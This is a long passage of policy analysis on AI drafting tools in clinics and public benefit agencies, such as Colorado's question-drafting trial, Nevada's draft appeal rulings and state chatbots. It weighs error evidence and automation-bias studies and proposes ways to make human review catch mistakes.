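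The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read each message, since few would want to open a reply about test results with a disclaimer. It also gives them a reason to count a quick glance as a review. The law sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require the provider to open the patient's record. A patient who gets a message without a disclaimer can't tell whether her doctor wrote it, corrected a draft or only glanced at one before sending it. A clinic that relies on the exemption should therefore record who reviewed each message and what they changed.

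A disclaimer that software wrote a message doesn't make it safe to send without a clinician reading it first. A patient with a fever might still follow the message's advice to rest.

### Discharge and chart summaries

A discharge summary describes the hospital stay for the next doctor and lists what the patient should take at home. A chart summary condenses the record for a doctor about to see the patient. The model drafts both from text already in the record, so a doctor can check any statement in them against it. But she can find an omission only by reading the record itself, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

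Early models summarised patient records fairly well, with some gaps. In a 2024 test, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated AI summaries 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' summaries 4.50. Newer evidence is uneven. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of AI summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also describes a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, in which only one study analysed the risk to patients. The lowest hallucination rate comes from an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, but 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

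The mix of errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital differed from that in scribe notes. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 fabrications, ten of them major, and one major omission. Nearly half of the fabrications concerned patients' physical function, a central part of a rehabilitation summary. A hospital therefore can't assume that a low error rate for visit notes will hold for discharge summaries.

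A summary can determine which facts a later doctor considers, even though it doesn't decide anything itself. Suppose the man who was tired and losing weight comes back six months later and sees a different doctor. If the chart summary lists his tiredness and a normal blood test but leaves out the weight loss, she may reasonably conclude that he needs more sleep. If she knew about the weight loss, she would probably look for cancer. She has full authority over the decision, but she would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

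Details invented by AI can also influence a clinician's decisions. If an AI scribe documents a normal physical examination after a telephone call, a summary may repeat the false finding, and the clinician may not examine the patient because an examination is already on record. Checking one document against the other would then seem to confirm the finding, because it appears in both.

A chart summary is green when it covers a small enough part of the record for the doctor to check, links each statement to its source and shows the dates it includes. The doctor should open the original notes for any fact her decision depends on. A summary of years of scattered notes remains amber.

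Even after a hospital's own error rate is low enough to move discharge summaries from amber to green, the doctor who treated the patient should check each summary before the patient leaves. The medicines list should come directly from the prescribing system, since a model that rewrites doses adds risk with no benefit.

### Plain-language rewrites

A model can rewrite a finished note or set of instructions in words a patient understands. This seems like the safest of the five uses, because the facts are already written down and only the wording should change. But the model may also add explanations that the original doesn't contain.

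*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examined 20 psychiatric notes that a language model had rewritten for patients. The researchers found 134 errors, an average of 6.7 per note. Speculation was the most common type and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. The model misinterpreted psychiatric terms in 12 notes. The sample is small, and psychiatric notes may be unusually hard to rewrite because they depend on fine distinctions. For example, changing "denies suicidal thoughts" to "you are not suicidal" turns a record of what the patient said into a medical conclusion.

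The patient is least able to notice such a change, since she needs the rewrite because the original is hard to follow. The clinician who wrote the original can usually compare the two versions in a few minutes. The use is green if she does so before the patient sees the new version and the patient can also get the original. Standard leaflets are a better place to start than individual notes, because one careful check can serve thousands of patients.

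### Appeals to insurers

When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, a model can use the refusal, the patient's record and the insurer's rules to draft an appeal letter arguing that the treatment meets those rules. A clinician or billing specialist checks the letter and sends it. The insurer has already decided against the patient, so a clumsy letter usually does less damage than a wrong dose. A failed appeal can still delay care, and some insurers limit how many times a patient can appeal.

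The main danger is that a model told to argue for approval will overstate the case. It might write that a patient "failed" physiotherapy when the record shows she went to two sessions, or cite a study that doesn't exist. An insurer's reviewer who spots the false claim may doubt the rest of the letter, and if nobody spots it, the clinic has obtained payment with a false statement.

The sender can check nearly all of this at a desk. Every clinical claim should cite a dated entry in the record, and someone should open each cited study and confirm it supports the argument. With those checks, the letter is green. A billing specialist can check the dates and the insurer's rules, but a clinician should approve any statement about why the patient needs the treatment. If the record lacks the reason, as it would for the scan after the scribe left out the weight loss, the clinician should correct the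 record openly with a dated addition before anyone puts the reason in a letter.

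## Drafts and fact-finding in benefit offices

A caseworker who checks an AI draft has usually never met the claimant, so she can compare the draft only with the file. This matters little for some drafts, such as questions to the claimant, because a bad question wastes only a little time and the answer still adds to the file. Software that reads pay stubs, drafts rulings or writes program code needs more checking. Chatbots and AI callers speak to the public without anyone checking each sentence.

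### The Colorado trial

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an official called an adjudicator decides whether the claimant earned enough beforehand and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the claimant's account differs from the employer's or leaves something out, the adjudicator sends written questions to one or both of them. This fact-finding can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own spreadsheets of old questions to copy from.

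Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested whether AI could help write the questions. They further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a small open model, on the state's past claims. The first version reads a claim and suggests topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. The second version then drafts questions, which she can edit, delete or add to.

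Old case files contain questions but no instructions for writing them, so the researchers had larger models infer an instruction that could have produced each set of questions. They used only questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. The claims data couldn't leave the agency's secure system, so both models ran inside it, which ruled out commercial models hosted elsewhere.

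In the trial, eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated weeks with and without the AI tool, and each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts. Six of the agency's quality reviewers and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the state had originally sent, or unedited questions from the model.

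The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators said it helped them finish easy cases quickly, but in complex cases they spent the time they saved on editing. They asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. They followed up on 87% of claims either way, so easier drafting didn't lead them to question more people.

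| Drafts compared | What the reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI, or adjudicator alone | No clear preference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Adjudicator with AI, or model alone | Adjudicator with AI (p < 0.001) | 202 |
| Model alone, or the state's original questions | Model 54%, original 31% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone, or the state's original questions | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |

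All eight adjudicators found the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time.

### Why the comparison group changes the verdict

Reviewers preferred the model's questions to the state's original ones by 54% to 31%, but the evidence for that preference is weak (p = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05). More importantly, they preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals by a wider margin. An agency that compared its new questionnaires only with last year's would have credited the software with an improvement that adjudicators also made without it.

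Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the original questions did so badly. The agency chose the participants, who may have been better than its average adjudicator. They worked without a backlog, on a screen that put the details of each claim in one place. They also knew researchers were studying them, which can make people more careful, a Hawthorne effect. If the better screen or the lighter workload made the difference, the agency could get much of the benefit without a language model.

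The researchers still expect the tool to help during a surge in claims, because they think the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That seems a little generous, since their reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators to the model. A decent draft would plausibly help a new recruit with a hundred claims waiting, but the trial included no new recruits and no backlog.

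Two adjudicators in the trial said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Without AI, reviewers strongly preferred the other adjudicators' questions to theirs, but with AI the gap disappeared. This is the trial's most promising result, because a claimant's chances shouldn't depend on which adjudicator handles the case. However, it compares two people with five, and the researchers grouped the adjudicators by their survey answers, not their years of service. Whether AI helps less experienced staff is therefore still a guess, though an agency could test it cheaply on its next group of recruits.

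Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts, so the editing was worthwhile, but staff with a backlog might edit less. Nobody sent the new questions to claimants, so the trial didn't test whether they would lead to quicker or more accurate decisions.

Using AI to draft questions for claimants is green if the adjudicator reads the claim before seeing the suggested topics, edits the draft, and includes an open question so the claimant can raise something everyone else missed. It becomes amber if the questions go out unread or the tool also interprets the answers. Utah's system does both, according to *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from its supplier, Novatio Solutions. The system questions claimants directly,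 then gives the adjudicator a summary, a timeline and "relevant legal insights". The press release contains no measured results. An adjudicator using such a system should at least see the claimant's own words next to the summary.

### Reading documents and checking cases

Michigan uses optical character recognition, which turns images of text into data, to copy figures from documents such as pay stubs into case files. Staff can then verify the figures. This checking is necessary even when the software is accurate. If it reads 99% of fields correctly and a household sends four pay stubs with five fields each, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 fields is wrong, assuming the errors are independent.

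Extraction is green if the caseworker sees each figure beside the image it came from and confirms it before the system calculates a benefit. It becomes amber if she checks only the figures the software marks as uncertain, because the software can misread a figure without marking it.

Checking can also use up the time saved. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on AI in benefit agencies, describes a rule-based bot that began preparing SNAP renewals for Connecticut's caseworkers in 2021. The average number of days to a decision rose, although other delays can affect that figure. Officials thought poor training had made workers distrust the bot and redo its work. In one state that tried such a bot, some workers thought its requests for review came from a colleague who was avoiding work.

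In March 2026 the chief operating officer of Michigan's human services department told legislators that staff could review relatively few SNAP cases by hand. The department's AI case-reading tool would let them scan every case before benefits were paid and focus on those most likely to contain an error, according to the Michigan Advance, a news site. The story gave no accuracy figures.

The same official said the tool could find the cases "most likely for fraud". But the federal error rate that the state wants to lower doesn't measure fraud, and many payment errors are honest mistakes. A caseworker may be more suspicious of a family flagged for "possible fraud" than of one flagged because "these two figures differ". The tool also checks cases before payment, so it won't find families the state wrongly refused unless the department runs it on refusals too. The error rate doesn't count wrongful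 refusals, so it gives the state no reason to do that.

Case reading is green if each flag shows the caseworker the two entries that disagree and she can open both documents. Michigan's version is better treated as amber because it also chooses which households get a second look, for reasons that a caseworker may not be able to check. It would become red if a flag automatically stopped a payment. Ho and colleagues report that California's unemployment agency stopped paying 1.1 million claims that a fraud-detection system had flagged. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate.

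### Draft rulings in Nevada

Nevada uses generative AI much closer to the decision. The state had too few referees to hear its backlog of unemployment appeals and began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A referee holds each hearing by video, and software transcribes it. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the AI tool then searches a database of state unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages and drafts a ruling. The ruling takes effect only if the referee approves it.

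In March 2026 the agency was weeks from launching the $2.6 million tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in the same publication, says the tool is now in use and claimants can't opt out.

Under Google's contract, at least 90% of the tool's decisions must be correct in the judgment of state workers. This is a target, not a measured result, and it allows up to 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 people would still get the wrong ruling. Referees also make mistakes without AI, so the agency would need to know how often they do to tell whether 20 in 1,000 was worse. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and didn't use all the documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed.

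The time savings are also uncertain. The agency says the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer with the tool, and most of the savings would come from complicated appeals, where a quick review is most likely to miss something.

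A Nevada referee has a big advantage over the officer who reads only a summary of a disability file, because she conducted the hearing and can remember the testimony, much as a doctor remembers a visit. But a draft ruling also includes a finding on whom to believe. Suppose a woman says she quit because her supervisor threatened her, and the employer denies it in a long statement full of dates. The draft might favour the employer because his account is more detailed, even though the referee found the woman convincing at the hearing. If the referee reads the draft before deciding whom to believe, she may start to doubt her impression.

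Nevada's tool is amber as long as referees check the evidence and the law behind each draft. It would be close to green if referees first recorded the outcome and their main reasons, and the tool only wrote these up with references to the transcript. The agency has time for this because its pandemic backlog is gone. The use becomes red if referees start approving drafts unchecked, because the tool is then deciding appeals.

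### Turning policy into code

Someone has to translate benefit rules from long policy manuals into software. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments, begun in 2024 as part of the Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge, that tested whether language models can help. Using SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states, the researchers asked models to answer questions about eligibility, summarise policy, extract rules such as income limits in a form software can read, and write code that determines eligibility.

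In the first experiment, when the researchers asked for all the eligibility criteria at once, the answers scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness. Completeness rose to 3.1 when they asked about one criterion at a time. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies. The models did better at turning policy into code when the rules were simple and the instructions detailed. For complex rules, they needed the policy documents and repeated human correction. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which would probably do better.

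An omission in code can do far more damage than one in a letter. Under the ordinary federal rules for SNAP, most households must meet a gross income limit, but households with an elderly or disabled member are exempt. A model might write code for the limit and leave out the exemption. The code would run normally and look complete to a reviewer who didn't know about the exemption. If a state decided 100,000 applications a year and the omission affected 1% of them, the system would wrongly refuse 1,000 households a year.

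Staff who review letters get a new chance to notice the mistake with each one, but they may review the code only once, before the system applies it to everyone. A caseworker who later looks at a refused application will see the right income, the right limit and correct arithmetic, with nothing to suggest that an exemption is missing. Income averaging spread through Michigan's fraud findings in this way, although people, not AI, wrote that rule.

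Testers can at least run the code on thousands of examples before it goes live. A policy specialist should invent households that fit each exception and work out the correct results by hand before seeing the code. The model that wrote the code shouldn't also write these tests, since the same error about the rule might appear in both. The agency should then run the code on old cases that experts have checked.

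Using a model to summarise a rule for policy staff who have the manual open is green. Using it to write code for a live eligibility system is amber even with careful review, because one missed error can affect many people. The use would be red if the agency let a model change the code without review and the system could refuse claims.

Standard letters carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Indiana's workforce agency uses Google's Gemini to rewrite unemployment documents in plain language, and staff check each one for accuracy and meaning before publication. WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents* reports that the agency had published 58 of them. This is a good green use, but some documents have more than 100 versions for claimants in different circumstances. Staff need to check the versions as well as the basic text, or a wrong appeal deadline could reach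 every claimant who receives a particular version.

### Chatbots that answer claimants

Ho and colleagues found unemployment chatbots in 25 states and asked each one three questions. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to provide, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Most of these chatbots matched questions to answers written in advance. Georgia had said its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three questions.

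Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and these did much better. The researchers gave them 11 harder questions and compared the answers with the states' guidance.

| State | Correct answers out of 11 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 wrong |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 wrong |
| Florida | 9 | 1 wrong, 1 unanswered |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 wrong, 3 unanswered |
| South Dakota | 3 | 5 unanswered, 1 contradictory, 2 with figures nobody could verify |

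Michigan's total may be too favourable, because the article elsewhere describes two wrong answers from the state's chatbot. Eleven questions are also too few to rank the states reliably, and a generative chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. The audit dates from July 2025, so the chatbots may have changed since.

None of the chatbots agreed with a user who insisted that being unhappy with a boss was enough to qualify, and most explained which problems at work might count. They had more trouble with sums and dates. Florida requires total earnings of at least 1.5 times those in the claimant's best quarter, so someone who earned $3,000 in her best quarter needs a total of $4,500. Florida's chatbot stated the rule correctly, then told a user with that best quarter and a total of $7,000 that she had earned too little.

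Michigan's chatbot made a subtler mistake. The state looks at earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters. The chatbot explained this rule correctly but then picked the last four. A seasonal worker who earned most of her money in the earliest of the five quarters, which the chatbot left out, could wrongly conclude that she didn't qualify.

If she decides not to apply, no caseworker will see the mistake, because there will be no claim to review. She probably can't hold the agency to the chatbot's answer either. US courts almost never bind the government to wrong advice from its staff, even when someone loses benefits by following it, and Ho and colleagues expect them to treat chatbot advice the same way. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misinformation, but Air Canada is a private company.

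Without a chatbot, claimants may wait a long time on the phone and still get wrong advice. During the pandemic, unemployment claimants in Florida and Wyoming reported waiting eight hours or more on the phone. The federal tax agency's phone staff gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time in 1987. By 2008 their error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer. There are no similar figures for unemployment call centres, which often put their newest staff on the phones. An agency could ask its chatbot and its phone staff the same questions before deciding which to rely on.

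A chatbot that only shows passages written and checked by staff is green. One that writes its own answers is amber, because nobody reads them before the claimant does. To keep it amber, the agency should use ordinary software for sums and dates, test the chatbot again after every update, and let users save the conversation. The chatbot should never tell an individual that she is ineligible. It should tell her that she can apply and that a person will decide. Federal labor guidance already reserves advice on an individual's eligibility for merit staff, and Indiana's chatbot seems to have given such advice. If a chatbot blocks someone from continuing an application, the use is red, because it has turned her away without anyone judging her case.

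### An AI caller in Kern County

Kern Family Health Care, a Medicaid health plan in California, uses AI software called Angelica to phone members when their coverage is due for renewal. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports that Angelica has made more than 800,000 calls since late 2025 for the plan, which has 387,000 members. The software speaks over 30 languages and books appointments with staff, who check the paperwork. The county, not the plan, decides who is eligible.

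The plan has spent about $370,000 on the software, or roughly 46 cents a call, and estimates that the same calls would have cost $2.4 million in staff time. Vanessa Barahona, a member who cleans offices, had set aside her renewal packet when the software, Angelica, called her in Spanish. She took about a minute to realise she wasn't talking to a person. The software booked her an appointment and moved it when she had to work, and she renewed in time.

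In April 2026, 94.9% of the plan's renewals succeeded. The calls may have contributed, but KFF Health News reported no figure for similar members who didn't get one. The plan's chief executive pointed out that about 80% of enrollments had renewed automatically under the pandemic rules and that this share later halved, but those figures aren't a fair comparison because they leave out people who renewed by sending in forms. The plan could measure how much the calls help by phoning a randomly chosen group of members a week before the rest and comparing how many in each group had renewed by the end of that week.

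The plan earns money for each member it keeps, so for now its interests match those of members who want to stay covered. Mark Duggan, an economist at Stanford, described a long-standing fear that insurers could use such software to pick the patients they want. A plan could do this by calling healthy members more often than sick ones, so regulators should check the call lists as well as the recordings.

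Angelica is amber because nobody checks what it says before a member hears it, but the risk is fairly low while it only handles reminders and appointments. It should say at the start of each call that it is AI and offer to connect the member to a person. A missed or misunderstood call should never count as a refusal to renew. The risk would rise if Angelica began telling members whether they met the new work requirements or filling in forms from what they said. The plan already uses Angelica to welcome new members and answer basic questions about benefits, and should test it on each new kind of question before letting it answer.

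## Designing a review that catches errors

Most of the green and amber ratings so far depend on a reviewer noticing the software's errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the required oversight. If so, requiring a reviewer may make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe. The agency can cite the reviewer when it is criticized, and the vendor can blame the reviewer for wrong decisions.

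Reviewers miss errors partly because of their workload. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). But experiments on doctors suggest that reviewers also miss errors when they aren't rushing through a full day's caseload.

### Errors that doctors sent to patients

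In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer 18 simulated patient messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

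At least 13 of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft with its error still in it. epocrates reports that only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, which is seven to nine doctors per draft. At least four doctors per draft therefore changed something but still sent the error, and a clinic that judged reviewers by counting edits would have mistaken them for careful ones.

The experiment was small, and the doctors didn't know the patients. A family doctor might notice that a reply doesn't account for her patient's heart condition, though a long inbox would make that less likely. Errors were also common, at 22% of drafts, and doctors who see one bad draft a week may be less alert than doctors who see four in a sitting.

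In live systems, clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one pilot in which staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another in which they used 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. That system's software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to look through. These figures show that clinicians don't send whatever the software offers, but not whether they rejected the dangerous drafts or just the ones that sounded wrong.

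### Wrong advice to trained doctors

When software recommends an outcome, the reviewer has to check it for mistakes without being swayed by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this problem with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six.

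| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Around 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average drop. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. All of them took the 20-hour training course, so its effect is also unknown, but the planted errors clearly still misled some of them.

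Long experience doesn't ensure that a reviewer catches errors either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

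| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product didn't exist, and a real one that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The figures therefore measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, rather than the error rate a hospital should expect. The first ten mammograms are still relevant to anyone planning a pilot, because staff who start on easy cases may learn to trust the tool just before they use it on hard ones.

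Reviewers who ignore the software altogether also lose the benefit of its correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while wrong support made them less accurate than they were unaided. A review should therefore help people tell correct support from wrong support. This is hard, and a capable model doesn't guarantee it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well by itself, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their reasoning.

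There is less evidence on benefit offices. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) summarises research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, which found that people tend to follow algorithmic advice more closely when it fits stereotypes or existing racial biases. A reviewer with this tendency would miss errors that match her prejudices. If a fraud tool wrongly flags too many families from one ethnic group, she may confirm those flags and reject others, and the overall rate of rejected flags would still look acceptable. The effect may vary between offices, so an agency should compare its own staff's corrections across groups of claimants.

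### What reviewers need

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which campaign on technology and benefits. They accept much of Green's evidence and advise agencies to ask first whether to use an algorithm at all. Where an agency does use one, they think review can reduce harm if reviewers have enough power, time, information and training.

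The agency should put in writing who is responsible for the decision and how far a reviewer can change the software's result. For example, if software awards a disabled man 20 hours of home care a week, the agency should specify whether the reviewer can give him 35 or only adjust the figure by a fixed margin. It should also add staff as the software produces more output. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that paying for this will probably offset some of the savings that led the agency to buy the software.

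Staff should see the raw information a claimant supplied, not just the software's interpretation of it, and know how well the system performs for different groups. Training should include real cases in which the software was wrong. It should also avoid phrases such as "the computer has a mind of its own", which can lead staff to think a system is smarter than they are when it is only hard to understand.

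Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that little research supports the details of their advice. Existing studies don't settle which review techniques work in benefit offices or what the training should contain. Even for their general claim that human oversight improves outcomes, they cite Green's article, which is mainly an argument against relying on human oversight. Their proposals are sensible and come from people with experience of challenging such systems, but each agency still has to test them.

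### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the AI output is easy to change. Wrong AI output sways staff less if they have already made their own judgment, according to research by Agudo and colleagues that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite. An officer deciding a disability claim could read the medical evidence and record a provisional outcome with her main reason before seeing the model's recommendation. If the two differ, she would look again at the evidence on that point.

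This takes nearly as long as deciding without AI, so it makes most sense for recommendations that could lead to an adverse action or change a treatment. For a draft letter or message, reading the source first is usually enough. The software can enforce this by hiding the draft until the clinician has opened the patient's message.

A provisional judgment can also become a formality. If officers learn that the model refuses most claims of a certain type, they may start typing "refuse" before reading the file. Supervisors can look for provisional entries made within seconds of opening a case and for officers who nearly always switch to the model's answer when it differs from theirs.

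### Linking each claim to its source

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Giving them the software's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more. A link to the evidence is more useful. If a draft gives a woman's March earnings as $2,100, one click should open the pay stub at that figure.

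Links from a draft to its sources do little to help a reviewer notice what the draft leaves out. One remedy would be to show the reviewer which parts of the file the draft never cites. In a 200-page disability file, that list might include a specialist's letter, which the reviewer could read before deciding. Much of the list would be irrelevant, so checking it makes more sense for decisions that justify the time than for routine letters.

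Software can also warn reviewers about doubtful output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

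This easy change produced a useful gain, though the trial can't show which of the two cues was responsible. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a doctor less careful than no light at all. An agency that adopts these colours should use them to choose which outputs get extra attention, and should still review every green one.

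### Planting errors and tracking overrides

A hospital or agency can repeat Biro and colleagues' method with its own staff. A supervisor puts known errors into a few drafts, and the system blocks those drafts from going out even if the reviewer misses the error. The planted errors should resemble errors the tool actually makes. For patient messages, they would include replies that miss an urgent symptom as well as obviously wrong doses.

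Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 30%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. One reviewer's results on five planted errors mean very little and are a poor basis for disciplining her. The agency should also count how often reviewers reject good drafts, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

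Edit and override rates are easier to collect, but a low rate can mean either good software or inattentive staff, as with the unedited Davis notes. Planted errors help distinguish the two, but changes in the rates over time are informative even without them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop. They also want agencies to record when, why and for whom staff override the software. If caseworkers keep raising the care hours of people with cerebral palsy, for example, someone with more authority should correct the system so that caseworkers don't have to fix each case themselves.

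Overriding the software should take the reviewer no more effort than agreeing with it. If she can accept a refusal with one click but needs a written justification and her supervisor's approval to reverse it, she will accept more refusals by the end of a long day. Asking for only a short reason either way would make the effort equal. Managers should also avoid ranking staff by speed or by how often they agree with the software, because such targets may reward an insurer's physician for signing refusals within seconds.

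### When the person decides and the model checks

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, AI reviews the clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They examine the patient and enter their findings, tests, diagnosis and treatment. AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, checks each entry when the clinician moves on from it. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns and a yellow bell for advice the clinician can ignore. If it shows a red pop-up, the clinician must read and acknowledge it before continuing, but still makes every decision.

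*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians checked the records for errors without knowing who the patients were.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
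| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These are large gains for real clinics, but the results also imply that about three in ten visits with the tool still had a diagnostic error and nearly half had a treatment error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Because the physicians judged written records, some of the drop in errors may reflect fuller notes. Several authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others work for Penda.

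Penda had to adjust when the tool gave feedback and how often it raised alerts. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to raise the threshold for red alerts about missing history, because people learn to ignore constant alerts. During the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors themselves.

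In the reverse order, the clinician decides first and the model then checks her decision. If the model misses a mistake, her decision stands, as it would have without the tool. If the model flags a correct decision as wrong, she might change it, although Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The clinician still does all of the original work, so a clinic should adopt this arrangement to improve care rather than to save time.

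Benefit agencies could use a model to check refusals. After a caseworker decides that a household doesn't qualify, the model would search the file for evidence against the refusal, such as an exemption nobody applied or a pay stub counted twice. It could flag the case for the caseworker to reconsider but couldn't turn an approval into a refusal. This use would still be amber, since the model proposes a different outcome, but it could catch wrongful refusals before they took effect.

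### What two minutes per draft can catch

Reviewing every draft takes a lot of staff time even when it catches few errors. Suppose an agency produces 1,000 drafts a day, and 5% of them contain an error that matters. Reviewers spend two minutes on each draft and catch 30% of the errors, slightly fewer than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught. They would spend about 33 hours a day in total and miss 35 of the 50 errors.

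- The drafts contain 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 errors.
- Reviewers catch 50 × 0.30 = 15 of them.
- The other 35 go out.
- The review takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 staff hours.

Catching each error therefore takes the agency more than two hours of staff time. In 250 working days, 8,750 errors in reviewed documents still reach patients or claimants.

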